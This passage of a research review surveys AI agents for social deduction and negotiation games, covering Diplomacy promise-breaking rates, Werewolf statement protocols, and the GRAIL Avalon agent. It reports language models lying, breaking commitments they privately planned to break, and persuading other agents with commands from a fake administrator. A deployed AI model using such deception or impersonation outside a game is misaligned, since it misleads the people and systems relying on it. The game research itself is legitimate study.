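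Bakhtin and colleagues had already identified one likely reason for Cicero's weakness as a negotiator. Cicero evaluates a message only by its effect on the current turn, not by how it might build or damage a relationship over the rest of the game.

### General language models in Diplomacy

By 2025, language models could play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave them a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The score combined years survived and supply centres, with a bonus for winning early.

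OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best. o3 led by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 points with it, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory, which would mean that negotiating hurt its results. But their reported p-values imply that the change in the lead, about 2.5 points, has a standard error of nearly 3, so negotiating may have made no difference.

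Instructions about moves had a much clearer effect. When the researchers told Devstral-Small to attack more and hold its position less, its wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten.

The models also broke many promises. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare four models' promises with their next orders, and found that the share broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay out of a conflict. Keeping a promise of support requires a correctly written order, and the models often got these wrong, so some of the apparent betrayals were probably mistakes. Others may have been deliberate. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that when language models broke commitments in other games, their private plans had usually described the breach beforehand.

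In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues had a model play Turkey and try to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Commands from a fake administrator succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies. An attempt counted as a success if the listener stopped labelling Turkey an enemy, even if it gave Turkey no military help.

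Human players who negotiate more tend to gain more. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated with larger gains in supply centres in the same game year. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was 0.24, which would account for about 6% of the variation in gains. These correlations don't show that talking caused the gains, since a player in a strong position may have more moves to discuss and more people wanting to discuss them.

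### Why intents transfer poorly to Avalon

Some of what Avalon players say would fit Cicero's method. "I'll approve this team" describes a move, and the vote soon shows whether the player did it. But an evil player can keep that promise as easily as a good one, so this reveals little about the speaker's role. The most important claims, such as "I am good" or "B is evil", are about roles rather than plans, and no move on the next turn can prove them true.

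Intents would also miss differences in wording that matter to Merlin, who could make a blunt accusation or express a vague doubt before casting the same vote. Cicero's filter for leaked plans wouldn't solve this, because it estimates how a message affects the recipient's current orders, and the Assassin may not act on a slip by Merlin until the end of the game. An Avalon agent would need to predict how each remark changes the listeners' beliefs about roles. DeepRole, which plays Avalon without talking, updates its beliefs about roles only from moves.

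Researchers could label the claims in old Avalon games as true or false, since the roles are known afterwards. But they have far fewer games to learn from than Cicero had, and its archive held more than 5,000 times as many messages as the Stepputtis transcripts. Later agents for Among Us didn't need such an archive because they learned to discuss the game without human dialogue from Among Us.

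## Werewolf agents that turn speech into a fixed set of statements

Researchers had Werewolf agents talking to each other years before language models could hold a conversation. They limited the agents to a fixed set of statement templates that a program could read without interpretation. An agent could still lie, accuse other players and announce its vote by filling in these templates.

Kajiwara, Toriumi and colleagues (2014) describe an early version of this approach in *Abstraction of Optimal Strategy in "Are you a Werewolf?" by Reinforcement Learning*. "I inspected A yesterday and he was a werewolf" becomes a declaration, made with 100% certainty, that joins two facts: the speaker inspected A yesterday, and A is a werewolf. Other operators link two statements with "because" or turn one into a request. Their simulations used only three kinds of statement: claims to hold a role, the Seer's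 results, and the medium's results. The medium is a player on the good side who learns whether the person just voted out was a werewolf.

Because the agents could make only three kinds of statement, they could play 100 million games per trial and learn which lies worked. The good team won 20.9% of games when the werewolves all posed as villagers, 36.9% when they faked a Seer, and 59.2% when they faked both a Seer and a medium. The possessed, a human who secretly sides with the werewolves, did best by claiming to be the Seer, and the good team's win rate then fell from 42.0% to 32.0%. These gaps are large for a game with so little speech, but they don't measure the effect of the lies alone, because the evil players' other choices may also have differed between these games.

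### The contest protocol

The AIWolf project, which has run Werewolf contests for programs since 2014, uses a protocol with a fixed set of statements. A statement combines a verb with players and roles. For example, "Agent 1 ESTIMATE Agent 2 WEREWOLF" means that Agent 1 suspects Agent 2 of being a werewolf. Agents use COMINGOUT to claim a role, DIVINED to report a Seer's result, and VOTE to say whom they mean to vote for.

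The AIWolf (2023) rules allow 23 types of message and treat anything else as invalid. Games have 5 or 15 players, who speak in turns and may send up to 10 messages a day. An agent with nothing to add sends a "Skip" or "Over" message.

The same agents play each other 100 times in a row and may remember earlier games. After each game, the server tells them everyone's role. An agent can count how often an opponent claims to be the Seer when it is and when it isn't, then estimate how likely that opponent's next Seer claim is to be true. These claims are easy to count because they all have the same form.

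People don't talk like this, so agents that know only the protocol can't play with them. The organisers added a natural-language division, AIWolfDial, and Kano, Aranha and colleagues (2019) held a first workshop for it. They saw Werewolf as a convenient step towards general dialogue systems because it mixes purposeful talk with small talk. Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) add in *AIWolfDial 2023* that researchers lacked a good test of conversation, and that Werewolf players who are vague or inconsistent tend to lose.

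In the 2023 contest, six agents played in Japanese and three in English, most of them using ChatGPT. Kano and colleagues found them much better than the previous year's, but what the agents said sometimes contradicted what they did. The organisers also doubted that the agents were working out roles by logic. Human judges scored the game logs on criteria that didn't count wins, so the developers of one agent, ChatWolf, openly put fluency ahead of winning. The protocol division ranked its agents by wins alone. By 2026 the natural-language division counted wins as well as judges' scores.

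AIWolfDial has since banned protocol statements from its conversations and allowed human players to join. Agents can still use typed statements internally if they can translate other players' speech into them. Minowa and Kano built an early converter of this kind, described in *Middle Expression and Its Converter from Natural Language for Conversation Game "Mafia"*. One 2023 agent used a language model to sort requests into three types and questions into four, then used rules to answer them.

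### Translating speech into a grid

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, took translation much further. Their agent has three parts. The Listener, a language model, turns each speech into claims of fixed types. The Thinker, a smaller neural network that takes no text as input, uses these claims and the votes and deaths so far to decide what to do and what to claim. The Presenter, also a language model, turns the Thinker's claims into a speech.

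The agent plays a nine-player game with three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Hunter. The Witch can save one player and poison one, and the Hunter can usually shoot somebody when he leaves the game. Wu and colleagues recorded about 18,800 games that people played on Fanlang, an online platform. The recordings contain about 6,000 hours of speech, which the researchers transcribed automatically with a character error rate of 3.7%.

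Speeches last about 90 seconds on average and tend to ramble, so the Listener first summarises each one in fewer than 200 words. It then extracts what the speaker said about each player, without checking whether it is true. With N players and M attributes, it stores these statements in an N × M matrix F, where the entry fₙₘ records what the speaker said about attribute m of player n. Wu and colleagues list 18 attributes, including "werewolf", "Seer", "poison" and "vote", so a nine-player game needs a matrix with 162 entries. Most attributes can take several degrees of certainty, from "is" and "might be" to "is not".

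The Thinker uses the same kind of grid to plan its own speeches. It fills in one cell at a time, so, unlike DeepRole's method, it doesn't need a list of whole speeches to choose from.

Wu and colleagues first trained the Thinker to imitate the human players, then improved it through reinforcement learning and self-play. In the practice games, each Thinker's grid went straight to the other players, with no language model in between. These were in effect protocol games, and they ran much faster than games in words. As a result, the Thinker practised only against opponents whose statements all fitted the grid.

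In games with people, the Listener also checks each speech the Presenter drafts by translating it back into a grid and comparing that with the Thinker's grid. If the two don't match, the Presenter writes another draft. After too many failures, the agent uses a rule-based speech instead.

### What the grid gained

Wu and colleagues set aside 300 human games and had several systems vote for a likely werewolf from the position of an ordinary villager. The human villagers had voted most accurately, and the Thinker came closest to them, ahead of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The language models mostly got worse as the days went on and the speeches accumulated, while the Thinker got better. Wu and colleagues also found that language models too often accepted players' claims about their own roles as true.

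The Thinker also helped GPT-4 lie. Human evaluators checked speeches for blunders, such as a werewolf admitting to being one. GPT-4's speeches as a werewolf passed 66.7% of the time without the Thinker and 96.2% with it. GPT-3.5's pass rate rose only from 24.8% to 28.6%, because it often failed to follow instructions not to incriminate itself.

In about 600 games that mixed these agents, the Thinker raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 33.0% to 45.0% and GPT-4's from 42.5% to 46.3%. It is unclear how much of these gains came from the typed claims, because the Thinker had also learned from thousands of human games how to vote and when to use poison.

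A comparison of three versions of the agent comes closer. All three used GPT-4 and a trained Thinker, but different information passed between them.

| What passes between GPT-4 and the Thinker | All games won | Won as good | Won as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the speaker's next action, as in Cicero | 34.4% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| Full grids from other players; GPT-4 suggests three grids for the agent's own speech and the Thinker picks one | 47.8% | 37.4% | 67.7% |
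| Full grids both ways, with the Thinker filling in its own | 53.5% | 41.6% | 75.2% |

Reducing each speech to a planned action lowered performance by 19 percentage points. This is good evidence that claims about roles matter in Werewolf, and it supports the suspicion that Cicero's intents would transfer poorly to games with secret teams. However, the drop exaggerates the value of the claims, because the planned actions were often wrong. Even a model trained for the task predicted votes correctly only about 43% of the time. Early speakers often name several suspects and choose between them after hearing the others. The change also affected both listening and speaking, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

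Wu and colleagues then had 13 people play 200 games, each with one person and eight agents. The people won 40.5% of the time, and the two kinds of agent won 46.9% and 45.3%. But the separate win rates for good and evil roles suggest that the people were evil in fewer than the expected third of games, and evil players won more often. With the usual share of evil roles, the people would have won about 43% of the time, close enough to the agents' results that the difference could be luck. The people did notice one weakness that other agents had missed. The werewolves tended to act together, for instance by all voting for the same player.

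### One message in the grid

Suppose player 7 says, "I was never sure about 4, and funny how 2 keeps defending him." A careful translation might look like this.

| Words | Typed claim | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "I was never sure about 4" | 4: identity uncertain | 7 says he has doubted 4 all along |
| "2 keeps defending him" | None | 2 has defended 4 more than once |
| "funny how" | 2: might be a werewolf | 7 only implies this, and the suspicion depends on 4 being evil |

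The word "never" makes a claim about the past. If 7 vouched for 4 on the first day, a listener who remembers it can tell that 7 is misrepresenting his earlier position. "4: identity uncertain" describes only what 7 thinks now, so nothing in the record can contradict it.

The second loss is the link between 2 and 4. The grid has a row for each player but no attribute for defending someone, so it can record a suspicion of 2 and a doubt about 4 but not the connection between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that before anyone mentions the defence, 2 is evil with probability 0.3, whatever 4's role is. If both are evil, 2 would keep defending 4 with probability 0.6. Otherwise, the probability is 0.2. If 4 turns out to be a werewolf, Bayes' rule raises the probability that 2 is evil to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56. If 4 turns out to be good, it stays at 0.3. A listener who has stored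 only "2: might be a werewolf" has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

The message is also evidence about player 7, who has cast suspicion on player 2 without accusing him and can deny it later. A werewolf might well talk like this to distance himself from his partner, player 4, if he expects the town to vote 4 out, but a cautious villager might too. Anyone estimating which is more likely needs to know that 7 only hinted, but the grid would look the same if he had said outright that 2 might be a werewolf.

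A real translation could be worse. In one of the 11 worked examples in the Listener's instructions, a player says he is unsure of player 2's allegiance and finds him lacking in credibility, and the answer given is "no result". The instructions also tell the Listener to skip quotations from other players, so it could drop the remark about 2's defence altogether.

The records suggest that the format rarely captures doubt. Wu and colleagues' translations of the human speeches contain about 621,000 typed claims, of which some 95% are flat assertions and only about 5% express any doubt. Either these players seldom hedge, or the translation, for which GPT-3.5 supplied the labels, removes much of the hedging. Wu and colleagues report that their format covers 96% of what the Listener extracted, but this is made up of 80% typed claims and 16% that they labelled irrelevant. Anything the summary left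 out isn't counted.

### The same statement in other words

Some of what agents discard when they translate speech into fixed statements may not matter. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested this with seven-player Werewolf games between agents that all ran on the same DeepSeek model. Each agent first chose one of 14 types of statement, such as "estimate a player's role" or "recommend an action", then put it into words, and the other agents saw only the words. Separating the choice of statement from its wording let the researchers rewrite a sentence while keeping its target, reasons and degree of certainty.

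They played 30 games and saved the position at the start of each day. They then replayed each day many times, rewriting the speech of one player at a time. In one experiment they made the player's vocabulary and sentences simpler, richer or merely different, and in the other they made the player blunter or friendlier.

Language models can respond differently to the same text, so the researchers also replayed each day with no rewriting. About 14% to 16% of the other players' votes still changed. Compared with a neutral paraphrase, simpler language changed 4.2 percentage points more votes (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.3), and richer language changed 3.9 points more. Neither difference is statistically significant after correction for the 15 comparisons in that experiment, and both shrink to about two points when measured against the replays without rewriting. Players' trust in the speaker,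 rated on a ten-point scale, barely changed. Bluntness and friendliness had no clear effect on votes.

Style also revealed little about the speaker's role. In 30 other games, werewolves were blunt in 87% of the remarks that could have been softened, and villagers in 88%. People may vary their tone more and react to it more strongly, so DeepSeek's lack of response to tone is weak evidence about them.

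The experiment also preserved much of what Wu and colleagues' grid discards. Li and colleagues rejected any rewrite that dropped a reason or added a "maybe". They tried turning direct statements into hints, but two researchers agreed that only one of 13 attempts kept the meaning. In one attempt, a player's remark that another looked like a wolf protecting his partner became an offer to let everyone else decide what "that pattern usually means". The researchers therefore left hints out of the replays. Their results suggest that an agent playing with DeepSeek models can safely ignore vocabulary and tone, but they don't cover hints such as player 7's "funny how".

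### Choosing when to speak

The Fanlang players spoke in a fixed order, so the grid had no need to record why somebody had spoken up or stayed quiet. AIWolfDial now has a track in which agents speak whenever they like, up to four times in a ten-minute discussion. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, built an agent for it that decides when to speak in four steps:

1. A new message, or ten seconds of silence, prompts the agent to think.
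2. It drafts one quick reaction and three more considered ideas for something to say.
3. It scores each idea from 1 to 5, considering how well it fits the conversation, whether it would help the agent's team and whether it might give the agent away.
4. If someone has addressed the agent, it answers. If the floor is open, it speaks when its best considered idea scores at least 4.0. To interrupt another player's turn, it needs 4.3.

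If no considered idea scores highly enough, the agent sometimes uses the quick reaction instead. It also saves its last message of the day to announce its vote.

The researchers compared it with a simpler agent that answers when addressed, stays silent when another player is addressed, and otherwise speaks 30% of the time. Each agent played 30 five-player games against copies of itself. Ten people watched real-time replays of three games from each agent and rated the conversations from 1 to 7.

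The new agent scored higher on all six questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. It scored 3.9 against 3.3 for the timing of speech and silence, and 5.0 against 4.3 for how engaged the players seemed. When asked which conversations felt more human, four people chose the simpler agent, three chose the new one and three had no preference.

The viewers' comments are more informative than the scores. Their most common complaint about the new agent was that players ignored direct questions. One viewer noted that this happened "even when it was their chance to clear suspicion". Tanaka and colleagues think the cause was probably delay, since the new agent calls a language model five times before it speaks and the simpler one calls it twice. Such a silence would look suspicious in a human player, but here it may only have reflected slow software.

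Tanaka and colleagues did not measure whether timing helped anyone win or identify a werewolf. Their method also changes what the agent says, because it picks the best of several ideas. Some viewers praised the new agent's arguments more than its timing. The experiment therefore does not show how much an agent loses by ignoring when people speak. When players take turns, a protocol can record silence, as AIWolf's "Skip" does. In an open chat, someone would first have to decide how long a pause must last to count as a statement.

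### When typed claims are enough

A fixed set of statements is enough when every player uses it, as in the protocol contests, because nobody says anything outside it. It also works well for information that players already give in a fairly standard form. When Wu and colleagues had people rank speeches, the Thinker's instructions improved GPT-3.5's speeches as the Seer only a little, since a Seer mainly has to report whom he inspected and what he found. A fixed set of statements can also fully express two players' rival claims to be the Seer, at least one of which must be false.

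Leaving out information can also protect an agent, as DeepRole's lack of access to the chat may have done. If a rousing speech and a dull one make the same claims, the Thinker receives the same grid for both.

Typed claims do badly when the evidence lies in how statements relate to each other: who defends whom, whether a player's story has changed, or which suspicions depend on others. Designers can add such relations, and Li and colleagues included a claim that two players are on the same team. But recording who is defending whom among nine players takes 72 cells, and recording why takes more. Each addition gives the agent more to learn, and opponents can still say things the designers didn't foresee.

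Avalon depends on these relations more than Werewolf does, because it has no Seer who can openly report an inspection each morning, and Merlin, who knows the most, has to hint. Any program that treats players' claims as evidence about their roles, including a probability model, must first determine which parts of a hint count as a claim.

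## GRAIL: combining a language model with a probability model in Avalon

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a puzzle. Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve are playing a game, and two of them are evil. Alice and Bob go on one mission, Carol and Dave on another, and both fail. If an evil player sabotages a mission 70% of the time, how likely is each player to be evil?

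A mission can fail only if it includes an evil player. There are two evil players and two failed missions, so one of the evil players is Alice or Bob and the other is Carol or Dave. That leaves four of the ten possible pairs: Alice and Carol, Alice and Dave, Bob and Carol, and Bob and Dave. Each of these pairs would have sabotaged both missions with probability 0.7 × 0.7, so the four are equally likely and the 70% makes no difference. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave each appear in two of the four pairs, so each is evil with probability 1/2. Eve appears in none of them and must be good.

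Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong. Rahimirad and colleagues quote a faulty answer that gives every player a 0.5 probability of being evil, because each supposedly appears in half of the possible pairs. Those five probabilities add up to 2.5 evil players instead of two. Rahimirad and colleagues report that larger models solved the puzzle but also struggled in longer games with conversation.

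Their agent, GRAIL, therefore uses a language model to read and write the chat and a separate program to track how likely each player is to be evil. Wu and colleagues divided their Werewolf agent similarly, but they turned each speech into a grid with 162 entries, while GRAIL's language model gives the program only one word about each player.

### Tracking suspicion with a graph

GRAIL plays six-player Avalon with four good players, two evil players and no special roles. It always plays on the good team.

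The program represents the game as a factor graph, a network of unknown quantities and the rules that connect them. The unknowns here are the six players' roles. Each rule, or factor, gives a score to a combination of roles, and a score of zero rules the combination out. One factor scores 1 if exactly two players are evil and 0 otherwise. Each player also has a factor of their own, which gives the probability that they are evil, judging by the moves so far. The total score for a set of roles r₁ to r₆ is

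score(r₁, …, r₆) = [1 if exactly two are evil, otherwise 0] × ∏ⱼ p(rⱼ | moves) × prior(rⱼ)

The last term is where the chat comes in. It is 0.5 for every player until the language model changes it.

A small neural network supplies the probabilities p(rⱼ | moves). Its inputs are the group that went on each mission, the vote that approved the group and the mission's result, but not rejected proposals. Rahimirad and colleagues trained the network on more than 100,000 games between people, nearly all from ProAvalon, without any of the chat. They later found that about 5,000 games would have been enough, because the network's F1 score for identifying evil players had reached 0.61 by then and more games hardly raised it. Calling everyone evil would score 0.50, so the moves are informative but far from conclusive when the network judges each player separately.

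The program then combines the factors using belief propagation, which passes numbers back and forth along the links of the graph:

1. Each player's own factor and prior supply a first estimate of how likely that player is to be evil.
2. The "exactly two" factor combines the other players' estimates. For each player, it works out the best score any set of roles can reach if that player is evil, and the best if that player is good.
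3. The program rescales the two scores to add up to 1, and the share for "evil" becomes its belief about that player.
4. It repeats the process until the beliefs stop changing, or 20 times at most.

GRAIL uses simple rules to choose its moves from these beliefs. As leader, it proposes the players it rates most likely to be good. It approves a group only if it rates each member's probability of being evil below 0.5, though it always approves the first proposal of the game.

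### What the language model contributes

In each round, the language model reads the chat and decides whether suspicion of each player should increase, decrease or stay the same. "Increase" sets that player's prior to 0.5 + β, "decrease" sets it to 0.5 − β, and "same" leaves it at 0.5. Rahimirad and colleagues choose β in advance, with values close to zero for early rounds, when there is little evidence, and higher values for later ones.

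They ask for a direction because language models handle numbers poorly. Results from CSP4SDG, the program Xu and colleagues ran on the Stepputtis transcripts, support this choice because language models that had to state probabilities themselves did worse than chance.

The drawback is that every suspicious remark in a round counts equally. With β at 0.1, "increase" multiplies the odds that a player is evil by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, whether the player made an awkward joke or nearly confessed. The language model also receives only the current round's messages and the earlier beliefs. If a player vouches for someone in the first round and denounces him in the third, the model has no record of the earlier statement.

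To illustrate an update with the puzzle, suppose that the network gives Eve a probability of 0 and the other four 0.5 each (these figures are invented). Alice then accuses Bob, who answers evasively. The language model returns "increase" for Bob and "same" for everyone else, and β is 0.1. Bob's prior is now 0.6 for evil and 0.4 for good, so every pair that includes him gains weight by a factor of 1.5 relative to pairs that don't.

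| Evil pair | Could both missions have failed? | GRAIL's weight before the chat | GRAIL's weight after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob | No | 1 | 1.5 |
| Alice, Carol | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Alice, Dave | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Bob, Carol | Yes | 1 | 1.5 |
| Bob, Dave | Yes | 1 | 1.5 |
| Carol, Dave | No | 1 | 1 |

The best pair with Bob has a weight of 1.5 and the best without him has 1, so GRAIL's belief that Bob is evil rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Its belief about Alice stays at 0.5, because the best pairs with and without her both have a weight of 1.5.

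That is a mistake because exactly one of Alice and Bob is evil, so if Bob's probability rises to 0.6, Alice's must fall to 0.4. GRAIL makes this error because its graph has no rule that a failed mission must include an evil player. The network can learn that players on failed missions are suspicious, but it scores them one at a time and can't represent the fact that exactly one of these two is evil. In this example, GRAIL would reject a group with Alice in it even though she is more likely to be good than evil. DeepRole would preserve the connection between the two players because it assigns a probability to each complete deal of roles. Rahimirad and colleagues did not measure how often this problem matters in real games, where votes and later missions give the network more evidence.

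### CSP4SDG's stricter rules

CSP4SDG includes the rule that GRAIL lacks. If a mission produces one fail card, it discards every deal in which nobody in the group is evil, so in the puzzle only the four correct pairs remain. It treats everything else as soft evidence, including votes and proposals, and scores each remaining deal a as follows:

S(a) = 10,000^(number of claims true in a) × (1 + total weight of the hints true in a)

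In one version, proposing a group counts as a hint that the whole group is good, with a weight of 0.5. A mild suspicion or a vote against a group has a weight of 0.2, and a vote in favour has a weight of 0.1. Another version weights each hint by how much it would reduce the program's uncertainty.

If Alice says that Bob is evil, the two pairs that include Bob score 10,000 and the other two score 1, which raises the probability that Bob is evil above 0.999. If she says only that he looks suspicious, the probability rises to 0.55. The program's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the language model, which translates the chat, labels her remark a claim or a hint.

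If Bob replies that Alice is evil, the two claims cancel out and both players return to 0.5. If Carol then sides with Alice, Bob goes back above 0.999. The program in effect counts claims, so two evil players who tell the same lie outweigh one good player who tells the truth. Xu and colleagues prove that a high weight makes claims work almost exactly like hard rules when all claims are true, but evil players have strong reason to lie.

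In the Stepputtis games, the claims helped the program more from Percival's position than from Merlin's. The average probability it gave to a player's true role rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for Percival and from 0.63 to 0.65 for Merlin, who already knew who was evil.

Xu and colleagues also ran the program on AvalonLogs, an archive of games without chat. In its six-player games, evidence from votes and proposals raised an outside observer's average from 0.29 to 0.33, about the same gain as from claims in the Stepputtis games. The comparison is rough because the players were different.

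### Games between agents

Rahimirad and colleagues tested GRAIL in teams of four good agents against two evil ones. Each kind of good team played 80 games, 20 against each of four kinds of evil team. GRAIL won 60 games and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 won 57, so they were about equally strong. ReCon, the prompting method that drafts and revises each speech, won 34, and OpenAI's o4-mini won 30. GRAIL and ReCon both used GPT-4.1.

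GRAIL took much less computation to run. Its language model produced an average of 184 tokens (words or pieces of words) per round, compared with 1,793 for o4-mini, 2,176 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3,650 for ReCon.

The evil agents may have made the moves unusually revealing. The evil reasoning agents had instructions to sabotage missions by default, whereas a skilled evil player often plays success early to gain trust.

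Rahimirad and colleagues tested what each part of GRAIL contributed by removing the graph or the language model's judgements and playing 40 games with each version. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 405 billion, 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The win rates below come from a chart in the first version of their paper. The last column shows how well each model's "increase" judgements identified evil players.

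| Language model | Graph and language | Graph only | Language only | F1 score of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 98% | 60% | 42% | 0.73 |
| 70 billion | 72% | 60% | 18% | 0.60 |
| 8 billion | 78% | 62% | 2% | 0.47 |

The graph-only version with the smallest model had a win rate of 75% according to the paper's text, but about 62% according to its chart. By either figure, the graph alone did far better than language alone, and the size of the language model hardly affected the graph-only win rate.

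Adding language to the graph clearly helped the largest model, which won 39 of 40 games, up from 24. The two smaller models won five and six more games, which could be luck, and the smallest model's gain shrinks to one game if the 75% figure is right.

With the smallest language model, GRAIL's beliefs were most accurate when it gave the model's output little weight. Rahimirad and colleagues recalculated the beliefs from these games with different values of β. As β rose from 0.05 to 0.25, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.76 with the smallest model and stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 with the largest. They did not report the result for β = 0, so it is unclear whether the smallest model's reading of the chat improved accuracy at all.

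These comparisons measure the value of listening, because the graph-only agents still spoke. But they don't fully separate the effect of conversation from the effect of moves. Game events appear in the chat, and the language model is instructed to look for suspicious votes as well as suspicious talk, so it can use evidence that the graph leaves out, such as a rejected proposal. GRAIL's gain from "language" includes the effect of that evidence. The graph's evidence isn't purely about moves either, because it was learned from people who could talk to each other.

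The language-only version also had a handicap unrelated to how well it understood the conversation. Its belief about a player could take only three values: 0.5 − β, 0.5 or 0.5 + β. GRAIL approves a group only if its belief about every member is below 0.5, and the instructions recommend answering "same" when the evidence is weak. A cautious model would therefore leave most players at 0.5 and reject almost every group, and five rejections in a row lose the game. This rule may explain the 2% win rate as much as poor understanding does.

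A separate test gave the language models full control, with no graph and no such rule. The largest Llama model won only 10% of its games, while the 70-billion-parameter model won 35%. Rahimirad and colleagues read the chat and found that the largest model's good agents had agreed to evil players' requests, such as "I should be in the party". The same model won 98% of its games as part of GRAIL, where a request could affect a vote only by changing a prior.

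All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Without a graph, the leading models of 2026 did far better than chance on Saad and colleagues' synthetic games, so they probably need less help. Even so, Saad and colleagues supplied some of the logic themselves. When GPT-5.4 wrote their worked analyses, they required it to name the investigator's companion as evil whenever the two had been on a failed two-player mission.

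### Games against people

Rahimirad and colleagues also ran 15 sessions with 44 student volunteers. Two people usually played the evil team, while a third joined three AI agents on the good team. Each group played one game with GRAIL agents and one with o4-mini agents, in varying order. To disguise the agents, the researchers ran two groups at once, so that six people were in the room, and added typing delays to the agents' messages. Some participants still noticed that not all the players were people.

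The good team won ten of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and four of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The reported p-value is 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's statistics are consistent with a split in which only GRAIL's team won in eight sessions, only o4-mini's team won in two, and both won or both lost in the other five. If that was the split, the p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in GRAIL's favour, and a two-sided test would give about 0.11.

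The choice of baseline also favors GRAIL. The researchers used o4-mini because DeepSeek-R1 responded too slowly and unreliably, but o4-mini had won about half as many games as DeepSeek-R1 against other agents. GRAIL might have had little or no lead over DeepSeek-R1.

Carminati and colleagues calculated that in six-player games without special roles, a good team can win at most a third of the time if the evil team plays perfectly. GRAIL's team won twice that share, so its human opponents, whom the paper describes as novices, must have made mistakes.

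The evidence that GRAIL judged proposed groups well is firmer. It was better than its human teammates (p = 0.007) and o4-mini (p = 0.010) at approving groups of good players and rejecting the others. But the study included no games with a silent GRAIL or with the graph alone, so the win rate doesn't show how much the conversation contributed.

### How much the chat added

The best evidence on this comes from Rahimirad and colleagues' comparison of GRAIL's beliefs during games with and without the language model's judgements. In five-round games against other agents, the beliefs became confident and accurate by the third round with the judgements, and only by the fourth or fifth without them. Reaching accurate beliefs earlier is valuable in Avalon because three failed missions end the game.

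GRAIL separated good players from evil ones less confidently against people than against agents, but the language model's judgements made a bigger difference. Rahimirad and colleagues think this suggests that what people say and how they behave matter more in games with human opponents. This is plausible, because human evil players may give less away through their moves than agents instructed to sabotage, which would leave more to learn from the chat. But the evidence is thin, because the paper compares the shapes of two sets of curves without measuring the difference, and its first version had only four five-round games against people, compared with 13 against agents.

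GRAIL agents may also have recognized each other as teammates too easily. Their messages were repetitive, and people could often pick them out. The instructions for judging the chat suggest considering whether another player's beliefs match the agent's own. Agents that share the same graph and see the same moves will mostly agree, so each would tend to trust the others, who were always good. Similar wording and opinions could then help the good players identify each other without any prior arrangement. The chat might help less if the good players didn't reason the same way, or if an evil player learned to imitate them.

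### Persuading the other players

GRAIL's messages follow its beliefs less closely than its votes do. The language model receives the beliefs and an instruction to write like a college student, but no program checks its messages against the game record. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, found false statements about the game in 9% of GRAIL's messages with the largest Llama model and 25% with the smallest. The rates were higher for DeepSeek-R1's agents, at 20% with the full-size model and 33% with the smallest. In one example, a player argued against Jane by claiming that the last mission had failed with her on it, when the group had been Paul and Sam.

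Participants rated GRAIL's comments more helpful to the good team than o4-mini's, with averages of 3.82 and 3.09 on a five-point scale. Its lead over human good players is less certain, because the paper gives their average as 3.30 in one place and 3.57 in another. Most ratings came from the evil players, who knew which comments were right but were not the people GRAIL needed to convince. Rahimirad and colleagues still acknowledge that GRAIL often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively.

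The mixed-team games are a rough test of persuasion. Rahimirad and colleagues replaced ReCon agents on the good team with GRAIL agents, one at a time, and ran 40 games with each combination.

| Good team | Games won out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 4 ReCon | 8 |
| 1 GRAIL, 3 ReCon | 9 |
| 2 GRAIL, 2 ReCon | 17 |
| 3 GRAIL, 1 ReCon | 26 |
| 4 GRAIL | 27 |

A group needs four of the six votes, and the two evil players can supply two of them, so the good team can be sure of blocking a bad group only if at least three good players reject it. A single GRAIL agent that knows who is evil has to persuade two teammates, and adding one to the team brought only one more win in 40 games. Three GRAIL agents can block a group by themselves, and with three the team won almost as often as with four. These results are consistent with GRAIL's votes mattering much more than its arguments, although ReCon agents may be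 harder to persuade than people.

The games against people also had three GRAIL agents on the good team. Together they could block any proposed group without convincing anyone else, and they needed only one more vote to get their own choice approved.

GRAIL would need better control of its speech to play Merlin. Its graph represents who is evil, but not what the other players believe about GRAIL. Rahimirad and colleagues left out the special roles for this reason and plan to add second-order reasoning so that GRAIL can persuade and deceive as well as detect deception.

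## Among Us agents trained to listen and speak by reinforcement learning

Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model to discuss Among Us by having copies of it play the game together, without any human dialogue from the game. The model could already produce English, so self-play only had to preserve that ability. Cicero's training, by contrast, required an archive of human negotiations, and GRAIL's language model was not trained to discuss its game.

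### A text version of Among Us

Four good players and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms. At each step, a player reads a short description of the room, including who is there and who is leaving, and picks an action from a list. Good players have tasks to do and see nothing while they work on one. The imposter can kill a good player in the same room but must then wait before killing again.

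When a player reports a body, the survivors each speak twice in random order, in messages of at most 20 tokens, and then vote on whom to eject. The good team wins by ejecting the imposter or finishing every task, and loses when only one of its players is left. As in the video game, players can check some claims against what they saw.

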